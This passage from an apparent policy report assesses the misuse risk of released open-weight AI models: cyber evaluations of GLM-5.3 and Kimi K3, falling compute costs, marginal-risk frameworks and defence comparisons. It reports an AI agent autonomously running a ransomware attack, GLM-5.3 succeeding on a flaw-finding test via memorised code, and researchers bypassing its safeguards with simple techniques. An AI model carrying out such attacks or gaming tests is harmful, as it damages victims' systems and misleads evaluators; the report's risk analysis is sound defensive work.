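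One success in ten attempts is a very imprecise measurement, with a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The zero on ExploitBench is more precise, but a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 41 times in a row. Small differences between models also need careful interpretation, because CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier that month, not 24%.

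### Tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

GLM-5.3 has since overtaken Kimi K3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it can build complete exploits without human help, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that releasing such a model openly is risky. But they also cite a September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

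The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once and refused none (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. The company used the official weights, so an adapted copy might do better. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the best closed models on a separate index of cyber ability.

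Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. This result helps in judging GLM-5.3 as an online service, but it adds little to a worst-case estimate, which already assumes that the attacker has removed the model's refusals.

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and removed cyber-related material from the training. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which are also useful for hacking. Testing the shipped model would show whether the removal worked at all, but only a worst-case test could show how hard it would be to train the ability back in.

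### Why a score can be too low

Testers usually have less money and patience than the attackers they worry about. AISI estimates that a full run on the 32-step network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, the attacker with a $1 million budget in OpenAI's study could afford more than 20,000 runs, while AISI bases its averages on ten. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 give about 90%. Repeated failures on a live network could alert the defenders, but someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can fail many times without alerting them.

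The token limit has a similar effect, because a model that is still making progress when its tokens run out gets the same score as one that was stuck. Testers should therefore publish how far the model had got at several points during the run. AISI does this, and its curves show GLM-5.2 keeping pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalling. But AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference matters because a better harness might fix the planning but probably not the missing skill.

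Many tests also use simple harnesses. Wallace and colleagues gave their models little more than a browser and a command line, and they cite earlier work that got better results by dividing a task among several agents. They list other gaps, including small training sets and no attempt to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. AISI did not specifically try to get the most out of open-weight models, so it thinks its figures are slightly too low.

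Faulty settings can lower a score too. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5% to 10%. To guard against such mistakes, CAISI first checks that its copy of a model can reproduce some of the developer's published results. Most of these tests also run the model without human help, although a skilled attacker could step in whenever it got stuck.

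### Why a score can be too high

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. UK AISI / CAISI note that it has no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the end, so a model that keeps looking will eventually find something. A real network may have no complete route, or only one that its owner closes halfway through the attack. The model also starts with access to the network, so it skips another difficult stage.

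ExploitBench similarly gives the model a known flaw and its patch. A high score therefore shows skill at exploiting flaws that someone else has found, but is weaker evidence of skill at finding new ones.

Models may also remember the answers to a test. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, which it can't do when the flaw was there from the start. In some of these runs, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made, so not all of them were false successes. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, and telling the model not to reproduce remembered code didn't work either.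 Private tests written after the model's training are a better remedy, but they are expensive to make and become less useful once their contents leak.

The errors in the two directions may not cancel out. With more attempts and better training, Kimi K3 could succeed reliably on the undefended network where it succeeded once, but it might still fail against a company that monitors its systems. Testers can reduce this uncertainty only by changing one condition at a time, for example by adding defenders to the same network or giving the same model a better harness.

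### When to test a released model again

The weights of a downloaded model don't change, but a test result also depends on the training methods, tools and budget that the testers used. Retesting makes sense when someone publishes a much better harness, a cheaper way to fine-tune, or a derivative that clearly outperforms its parent. It also makes sense when computing costs fall, because the same attacker can then afford more attempts, or when a model does something in a real attack that testers had thought it couldn't do.

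A test sometimes needs replacing because it cannot distinguish between models. All models scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025, and a network that every model completes would be equally uninformative. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have now beaten the hardest network AISI had built. The US average of 28.5 steps from July is therefore no longer a good measure of the best closed models.

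Yearly testing would be too slow, because Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months. But nobody can retest every derivative, since adapting each one takes computing power, and Casper and colleagues see no established way to do this for thousands of models. It makes sense to concentrate on the strongest models of each size, including those small enough for a laptop. An older model matters less once a stronger one is just as cheap and easy to run, because an attacker has little reason to choose the weaker one.

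Testers who keep the exact weights, harness and settings they used can later run the old model with new tools and see how much of any improvement comes from the tools alone. They can rarely do this with closed models, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the version they first used.

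## How the danger of an old model changes

The danger of a model can rise or fall after release, even though its weights stay the same. It depends on how much ability people can get out of the weights, what it costs to run them, how skilled the users are and how well protected their targets are. A model that looked harmless in its developer's tests can become useful to criminals a year later, or a model that caused alarm at its launch can stop posing much danger.

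An old model can also become less important without becoming weaker. Its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it, falls almost to zero once an attacker can download a better model. This doesn't make anyone safer, because the attacker can use the better model instead.

### Llama 3.1 405B and later training methods

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest language model, in July 2024. Two months later OpenAI previewed o1, a closed "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Working this way helps most in mathematics, science and programming. Nobody outside the leading companies had a cheap way to add this ability to Llama.

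That changed in February 2025, when researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 questions with worked reasoning collected from one of Google's models. They used it to turn a smaller Qwen model into a reasoning model, and the same approach could cheaply turn Llama 3.1 405B into one. In August 2025, the company Nous Research released Hermes 4 405B, a reasoning model built on Llama's weights, though it used far more training examples.

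Even worst-case testing in July 2024 would have missed the new ability of this version of Llama, because testers can only use methods they know about. The ability came partly from the answers of a newer model that Meta did not make and could not control. As newer models improve, their answers also become better training material for old ones. A model's score on release day can be a poor guide to what people will eventually get it to do. The amount of computing used to train it may be a better guide, since later methods mostly bring out abilities the model gained in its original training.

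The retrained Llama mattered less than it might have because DeepSeek had already published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that was much cheaper to run. If DeepSeek had kept R1 private, a retrained Llama could have become the most capable open-weight reasoning model. So if developers stopped publishing new weights, released models would probably continue to improve for some time, as people applied new methods to the best of them.

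### Gains from post-training and harnesses

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure how much a model can gain after its original training, though it is now dated. It reviewed published techniques of five types: giving a model tools, prompting it better, organising its work with extra software, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Because the techniques improved performance on different tasks, the paper expressed each improvement in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model trained with five times the computing and no browser, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

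Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a gain on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every task. Developers have also built many of these techniques into their models since 2023, so adding them to a recent model would improve it less. The figures apply better to old models that never had such training.

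The further training that produced GLM-5.3 took a company's resources, but harnesses are cheaper to improve, and anyone can reuse a good one. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, describes two attempts to match Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. Niels Provos, a security researcher, replicated some of its findings with a harness around older commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Aisle says its harness, running widely available and open-source models, matched or beat Mythos's findings in some open-source programs. Aisle is describing its own product, and results on some programs don't show how the systems compare on others. Still, both cases suggest that a better harness can give older models part of a new model's advantage without further training.

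### More skilled users

People who misuse models also learn from experience and from one another. One expert can write a tool that thousands of beginners use without understanding it. This has already happened with the removal of safeguards, which sped up sharply after someone automated it.

Attackers are also learning to let models work alone. According to Aspen Digital, the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026 what appears to be the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. During the attack, the agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds without human direction. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how many attackers have learned to do this.

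### Cheaper computing and the 13-fold estimate

The cost of running a model matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Generating a page of instructions takes very little computing, so someone who wants advice on making a weapon can afford it on the day the model is released. A hacking campaign may need thousands of long attempts, and attackers can afford more of them as the price falls.

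In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 it had fallen by about 47% a quarter. After four such quarters only about 8% of the original cost remains, which is a 13-fold fall in a year. If reaching a certain score costs $100 today, the estimate implies:

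$100 ÷ 13 ≈ $7.70 after one year

$7.70 ÷ 13 ≈ $0.59 after two years

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, something that cost $100 would cost about $21 after a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

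These figures describe the cheapest model available at each date. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The saving came from switching to a different model, not from a 725-fold drop in the price of o3.

For one fixed set of weights, the price falls much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the advertised prices of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, prices fell by about 40% a year, but they did not fall from January to July 2026. Advertised prices include the seller's profit, so the price of computing is a better guide for someone who runs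 a model on their own or rented machines. Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing. If this compares continuous rates of decline, the price of computing falls by about a third each year.

Here is what each rate would do to a $100 bill if it continued for two years:

| What the estimate follows | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model that reaches a given score (Roodman) | $7.70 | $0.59 |
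| Price adjusted for capability (Zhu) | $60 | $36 |
| Computing (derived from Roodman and Bye) | $65 | $43 |
| Advertised price of one unchanged model (Zhu) | $93 | $87 |

Llama 3.1 405B shows why the rates differ. Even at 4 bits per weight, its 405 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, so they need three 80-gigabyte chips. Better software can make the model run somewhat faster, but it will always be large. A person who wants the same ability for less money can download gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one of those chips.

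The 13-fold figure is therefore relevant to released models as a whole, as long as new ones keep being released. Even then, it applies with a delay, because the cheapest model at a given date may be closed, as both o3 and Luna are. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests the delay is fairly short, since the best open models that ran on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind.

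Other estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. None of these benchmarks measures hacking or laboratory work. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at constant quality, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result. The 13-fold estimate is therefore reasonable for exam-like questions but uncertain for a long attack.

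The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) uses Epoch's work to argue, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, that the open-model threat is smaller than it looks because the newest models are both smarter and cheaper at any given level of performance. This gives ordinary customers a good reason to stop using an old model, but it is a weaker reason for criminals, who may gladly pay more for a model that refuses nothing and keeps no records. If the cheaper new model is also open-weight, criminals benefit from the lower price too.

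### What makes an old model less dangerous

The simplest reason an old model becomes less dangerous is that its targets change. A model may be able to exploit a flaw in a particular version of a program, but that ability is useless against a computer whose owner has installed the fix. The general ability to find and exploit flaws remains useful, because new software brings new flaws.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that a deployed model's weights are frozen, so a model trained in January has no information about a software library released in March. An attacker can partly make up for this by giving the model a search tool or the new documentation, so outdated knowledge limits a bare model more than one with a good harness. It is hardly a limitation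 in fields where the dangerous knowledge is decades old.

People may also find an old model's output easier to recognise. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults recognise roughly 71% of the pictures made by early Midjourney models as AI-generated. For image generators that came out in 2025 or later, their success rate drops to 54%, which is close to guessing. A fraudster who needs a convincing photograph therefore has good reason to avoid an old image generator. But the survey compares old models with new ones, so it does not show that people get better at spotting images from the same model over time. People also still miss more than a quarter of the images from the early models.

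Finally, newer models can make an old one irrelevant. The security-testing company XBOW said that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if Z.ai had released it half a year earlier. The model would have been the same, but attackers would have had fewer alternatives and defenders less time to prepare.

A newer model doesn't replace an older one for every purpose. Kimi K3, for example, could remain more useful for hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained without cyber-related material. An old model that runs on a laptop may also remain useful to someone who can't afford the hardware for a new one. And a stronger closed model doesn't fully replace a weaker open one as long as the closed model's safeguards hold.

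### Software flaws and pathogens

How quickly an old model becomes less dangerous depends mostly on what it helps people attack. When researchers find a software flaw, they normally tell the people who can fix it, and warn the public if those people take too long. *Random Developer's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts by a pseudonymous forum user, points out that this practice depends on flaws being fixable. In the physical world, some weaknesses have no fix, and others can only be reduced at great expense.

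Human vulnerability to disease is the most serious case, and it can't be patched remotely like software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, after one of the fastest development efforts in history. Most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. By comparison, Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a security flaw on the US government's list of known exploited flaws is 43 days.

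These times matter because defenders usually get some warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, which would give the world time to prepare for dangerous abilities before they spread. The essay applies this argument to AI systems that try to seize power, and treats human misuse as more troubling. Six months is enough to fix many known software flaws, but would not have been enough to develop the COVID-19 vaccine. Preparation for biological misuse therefore has to start before anyone knows which pathogen to expect, or focus on the physical steps an attacker would take, such as buying synthetic DNA.

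The harm from some image generators also does not fade with time. Synthetic child sexual abuse material harms the children it depicts even if everyone can see that the pictures are artificial. Better detection helps investigators and websites find such pictures, but it doesn't stop people from making them with a model from 2022.

### Whether safety work can be backdated

Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that old models will stay dangerous because "safety isn't backdated". Mcmurchie expects that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2, a leading closed model of late 2026, will be trivial to bypass in 2035, while some of its abilities, especially in biology, will be as deadly as they are today. Anthropic can withdraw Fable 5.2, but Mcmurchie expects an open equivalent to appear within a year.

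*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes work on model safeguards as largely a cat-and-mouse game, with new attacks appearing as soon as new defences do. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded, so those safeguards have to resist every later attack as they were originally built.

Developers can still add some protection outside the model itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that offers an old model as an online service could add such a filter to provide newer protection than the model came with, but only for people who use that service.

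But weak safeguards explain less of the future danger than Mcmurchie suggests. People can already strip the refusals from most open-weight models, so those models' safeguards can't get much weaker by 2035. A lack of safeguards also matters only if the model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in 2019 without any refusal training and has never added any, but the model is far too weak to worry about. It has only 1.5 billion weights, so no training method is likely to make it capable of serious hacking.

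Mcmurchie's conclusion holds up best for biology, mainly because human bodies will be almost as vulnerable in 2035 as they are now. Even there, the danger could fall if vaccines became faster to make or dangerous materials harder to buy. For hacking, a 2026 model will probably be a minor threat to well-maintained systems in 2035, though it could still work against old equipment that nobody updates. Models released between those years will likely be the larger worry by then.

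### How often to reassess each hazard

How often to reassess a model should depend on the factor that changes fastest and on how bad a mistake would be. Three months is a long time in hacking, since Epoch's estimate implies that the cost of a given score almost halves in that period. In biology the targets change slowly, but new models and training methods arrive just as fast, so a fixed schedule alone isn't enough. The intervals below are judgements, not an established standard. A reassessment can be a review of new evidence, with new tests only where something important has changed.

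| Hazard | What raises the danger | What lowers the danger | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through known software flaws | Harnesses that look up new flaws; cheaper attempts | Installed fixes; retirement of old software | Every month |
| Finding new flaws and attacking whole networks | Further training; better harnesses; cheaper computing | Defenders who find the flaws first; active monitoring of networks | Every three months, and after a major new harness or derivative |
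| Biological misuse | Training on specialist data; better biological design models; users with more laboratory skill | Faster vaccines and treatments; checks on purchases such as synthetic DNA | Every six months, and immediately after a significant new model or method |
| Deception with fake images | Fine-tuning for realism; cheaper hardware | Better detection; a more sceptical public | Every six months |
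| Synthetic child sexual abuse material | Specialised derivatives; tools that are easier to install | Fewer places to get the tools; prosecution of users | Every six months, and when a new tool starts to spread |

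## Estimating what the released stock adds to risk

A test shows what a model can do, but the harm people do with it also depends on how many of them want to misuse it, how often they try, and what they could have done without it. Researchers can combine these factors into a rough estimate of the harm that the released stock adds each year, which can help show which defences are worth paying for.

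### The basic calculation

The first step is to divide potential attackers into groups, such as skilled criminals and novices. Each group has a number of people, a chance that any one of them attempts an attack in a given year, a chance that an attempt succeeds with the tools available, and an average loss from each success. Multiplying these four numbers gives the group's expected yearly harm, and adding up the groups gives the total:

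expected yearly harm = sum over all groups of (people × chance of an attempt × chance of success × loss)

The stock's contribution is the difference between two such totals:

stock's contribution = expected harm with the stock − expected harm without it

Both totals are estimated with the same closed models, search engines and human help available to attackers. An attacker who couldn't download a model would often use one of these instead, so released models add only the harm beyond what attackers would cause without them.

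Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | People | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled criminals without the stock | 100 | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| Skilled criminals with the stock | 100 | 20% | 45% | 9 |
| Novices without the stock | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| Novices with the stock | 10,000 | 1.5% | 4% | 6 |

The stock raises the number of incidents from 10 to 15 a year, and novices cause four of the five extra ones. If a skilled criminal's attack does $1 million of damage and a novice's does $100,000, the expected annual loss rises from $8.2 million to $9.6 million. Skilled criminals cause $1 million of that $1.4 million increase, so a government that only counted incidents might mistakenly focus its defenses on novices.

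*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also multiplies the harm from AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service and can be higher for open weights, because people can copy and alter them. The paper's values for it are illustrative guesses, since there is little evidence on how much the form of release changes the harm.

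An attack's chance of success is usually a product too, because several steps must all work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, and the risk model links these chances to AI test scores. If an attack has four steps with a 50% chance each, it succeeds about 6% of the time. An AI model that makes one step certain doubles this to 12.5%, and one that raises every step to 60% brings it to about 13%. But if a fifth step succeeds only 1% of the time and AI can't help with it, the attack will almost always fail.

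The groups also affect one another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Only the more capable groups can make difficult modifications, but they can publish the modified models for ordinary users to download. Novices' chance of success therefore depends partly on what experts have already published, and a test that gives novices only the official weights could underestimate it.

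### An estimate for biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to the risk that one person or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic. It considers about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 of them could do it today. Very few would want to, so the estimated chance of such an epidemic is about 0.15% a year. An epidemic would kill an estimated 2.5 million people, and the middle estimate of expected deaths is about 2,000 a year.

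Righetti then supposes that a future AI system raises from 1% to 11% the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus, and also helps people plan an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year, because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti thinks such people are much less likely to try. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year.

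This increase is the difference in risk between a world with such an AI system, whether open or closed, and a world without it, so it doesn't isolate what the released stock adds. That would take another estimate in which attackers have only closed models. Open weights would account for most of the increase if those models' safeguards worked well, but little of it if attackers could easily get around them. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

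### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The best-known framework for such comparisons comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They measure the marginal risk of misuse against closed models or older technology, such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
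2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right in their conclusions, but they were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

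They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models let non-experts make them of a specific person on an ordinary laptop. This second conclusion has held up, but the first needs another look because open-weight models can now build complete exploits without human help.

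NTIA adopted the same idea in its 2024 report but set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must exceed the risk from other technologies, including smaller AI models. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from models already in circulation.

The third condition makes sense for deciding whether to publish a new model, but it includes the released stock in the baseline, so the stock's contribution to risk is always zero. Measuring that contribution requires a baseline without the stock. NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

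*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and describes developers as inconsistent about which one they mean. The choice can reverse the conclusion. In OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as the models already available, so it added almost nothing to the post-AI baseline. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on the test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting, so gpt-oss might have helped a novice a lot compared with having no AI.

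Many developers now use the post-AI baseline in some form. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models when judging their own. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

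In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues, from the research organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommend the most intensive testing for releases more capable than the best closed models and lighter checks for those well below them. This focuses testing on new capabilities, but it also means that a model needs less scrutiny if its developer waits for closed models to improve before releasing it.

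### Why one model's share can mislead

The five extra incidents in the invented example come from the whole stock. Suppose the stock is three models with similar abilities. With no open models there are 10 incidents a year. With any one of the three there are 14, with any two there are 14.5, and with all three there are 15.

Removing one model would prevent only 0.5 incidents a year, because attackers would switch to the other two. Removing all three would prevent 5. Each developer could truthfully say that its model adds only 0.5 to the current total, but these shares add up to 1.5, which leaves 3.5 incidents attributed to no developer. Measuring each model as if it were the only one released overcounts instead, attributing 4 incidents to each and 12 in total, when the three together add only 5.

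Dividing the 5 incidents equally gives each model about 1.67. This is a fair way to share responsibility among interchangeable models, but removing one of them would prevent fewer incidents than its share.

Some thresholds have the same problem. Under Meta's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches the critical level only if the feared event "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally capable models are available, neither can meet that condition, no matter how much harm they make possible together.

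Courts have faced a similar problem with industrial disease. Williams and colleagues describe a person who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems would hold every owner liable, even though no single owner could have prevented the illness.

The same reasoning applies to benefits. If hospitals can choose among three similar open-weight models, losing one does them little harm, but losing all three could do them a lot. A developer that compares its model's risks with those of existing open models should compare its benefits with theirs too. Otherwise it would weigh the full benefit of open weights against only the small risk its own model adds.

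The order of release matters as well. The first of the three models added 4 incidents a year when it came out. Suppose a rival would have published a similar model six months later anyway. Much of the first release's effect was then to make the harm start earlier. It caused about 2 extra incidents during those six months, and only 0.5 a year once the second model was out.

### How the baseline creeps upwards

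A limit on marginal risk can fail to limit total risk. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises risk by less than 5% compared with the models already available. Ten releases then each raise it by 3%. Every release passes, but together they raise risk by 34%:

1.03 × 1.03 × … (ten times) = 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

This happens because each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If the rule had kept the original baseline, the second release would have failed, since two successive 3% increases compound to 6.1%.

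The calculation assumes that each new model is somewhat more dangerous than the last. Ten copies of the same model would not have this effect, because most of them would add almost no risk.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out two ways such a rule could make things worse. A developer can stay under the limit by splitting a large increase into several small releases. Small increases from different developers also add up, so ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add about 10%. The post compares AI developers to laboratories that do dangerous research on viruses. If one laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a second equally careless laboratory does not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

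Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic, and also describe a faster version in which one careless company prompts many others to relax their safeguards at once. Tse and colleagues give a similar warning about successive releases and recommend that developers periodically check whether the threshold should change in light of the cumulative trend. But checking total risk requires a limit to compare it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the risk it would tolerate, often because the company relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

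A fixed baseline has its own problems. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it gets harder to find out what people could do without it. A fixed baseline also makes a new model look responsible for risk that earlier models created. Developers could avoid both errors by reporting the increase over existing models alongside the total increase since a fixed date.

### When refusing a release achieves little

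Defenders of open weights reply that withholding one model does little good if attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal (a free system for building websites) argues that a government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce the danger. A ban that just sent people to another country's model would fail the second condition. In the three-model example, this argument is largely right, because withholding the third model would have prevented only 0.5 incidents a year.

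According to Williams and colleagues, the argument holds only if attackers know about the alternative, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Two models with different strengths can sometimes do more harm together than either could alone. The argument also works poorly for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because a new model can bring in new users even if it is no worse than older models.

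The added risk also depends on who can get a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how quickly different groups would find one if a developer withheld a model. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). That is also the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for the group by then.

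Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or copy a closed model by training on its answers, find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year. The rate for ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, is 0.70. After one year, a release would add about 39% of the model's usefulness for the sophisticated attackers and 50% for the defenders. It would add nearly 100% for opportunistic attackers, who would hardly find any substitutes. The rates are assumptions, but they show how withholding a model can delay defenders more than its most dangerous users and still be worthwhile because it keeps the model from opportunists.

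The argument for release is therefore strongest when the substitute is another open-weight model that is just as capable, cheap and easy to use, because opportunists already have what they need. It is much weaker when the substitute is a closed model that only a well-funded group could steal or misuse.

The argument can hold for each developer and still fail for all of them together. If all three developers had withheld their models, they would have prevented all 5 extra incidents, and an agreement before the releases could have achieved this. *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection when it calls decisions based on marginal risk anti-cooperative.

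### Comparing defences by the harm they prevent

Since nobody can remove the stock, the more useful comparison is between defences. Suppose attackers reach their targets by several routes, and half of the 15 yearly incidents come through routes that a new defence covers. If the defence stops 40% of the attempts on those routes, it prevents 3 incidents a year:

15 × ½ × 40% = 3

The defence prevents six times as many incidents as removing one of the three models would. It also works whatever tools the attacker uses, so some of the incidents it prevents would have happened without any open-weight model.

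The simple calculation can overstate the benefit, because some attackers will try another route. If half of the attackers behind the 3 blocked incidents succeed that way, the defence prevents only 1.5. The benefits of two defences on the same routes also can't simply be added together. If the first stops 40% of the 7.5 incidents on those routes, 4.5 remain. A second that also stops 40% then prevents another 1.8, so together they prevent 4.8 rather than 6.

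Comparisons of defences should also account for what each defence costs and how serious the incidents it prevents are. In the earlier example, a skilled criminal's attack caused ten times the losses of a novice's, so preventing one skilled attack was worth as much as preventing ten novice attacks. A defence that stops many minor incidents could therefore be worth less than one that stops a few serious ones.

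The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* made this kind of comparison for biology by asking 46 experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in that scenario, the most advanced models also had to remain closed, with safeguards against jailbreaking, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to check their customers and orders.

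The two measures together removed almost 90% of the increase in the experts' estimates. But keeping models closed can't help with models that people have already downloaded, so defenders can't expect the full reduction in risk from the released stock. The checks on DNA orders would still work, because the attacker has to buy the material whichever model gave the instructions.

### Ranges and rare catastrophes

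A single number can make these estimates look more certain than they are. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the released stock raised that cost by 2%, a figure invented for illustration, it would add $10 billion, with a range of $2 billion to $20 billion. A real percentage would also have a wide range.

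Analysts can combine several uncertain numbers by having a computer pick a value for each from its plausible range, multiply them, and repeat this many times. Righetti ran 100,000 of these simulations. Without further AI help, the median result was 2,000 expected deaths a year, and 90% of results fell between 146 and 35,000.

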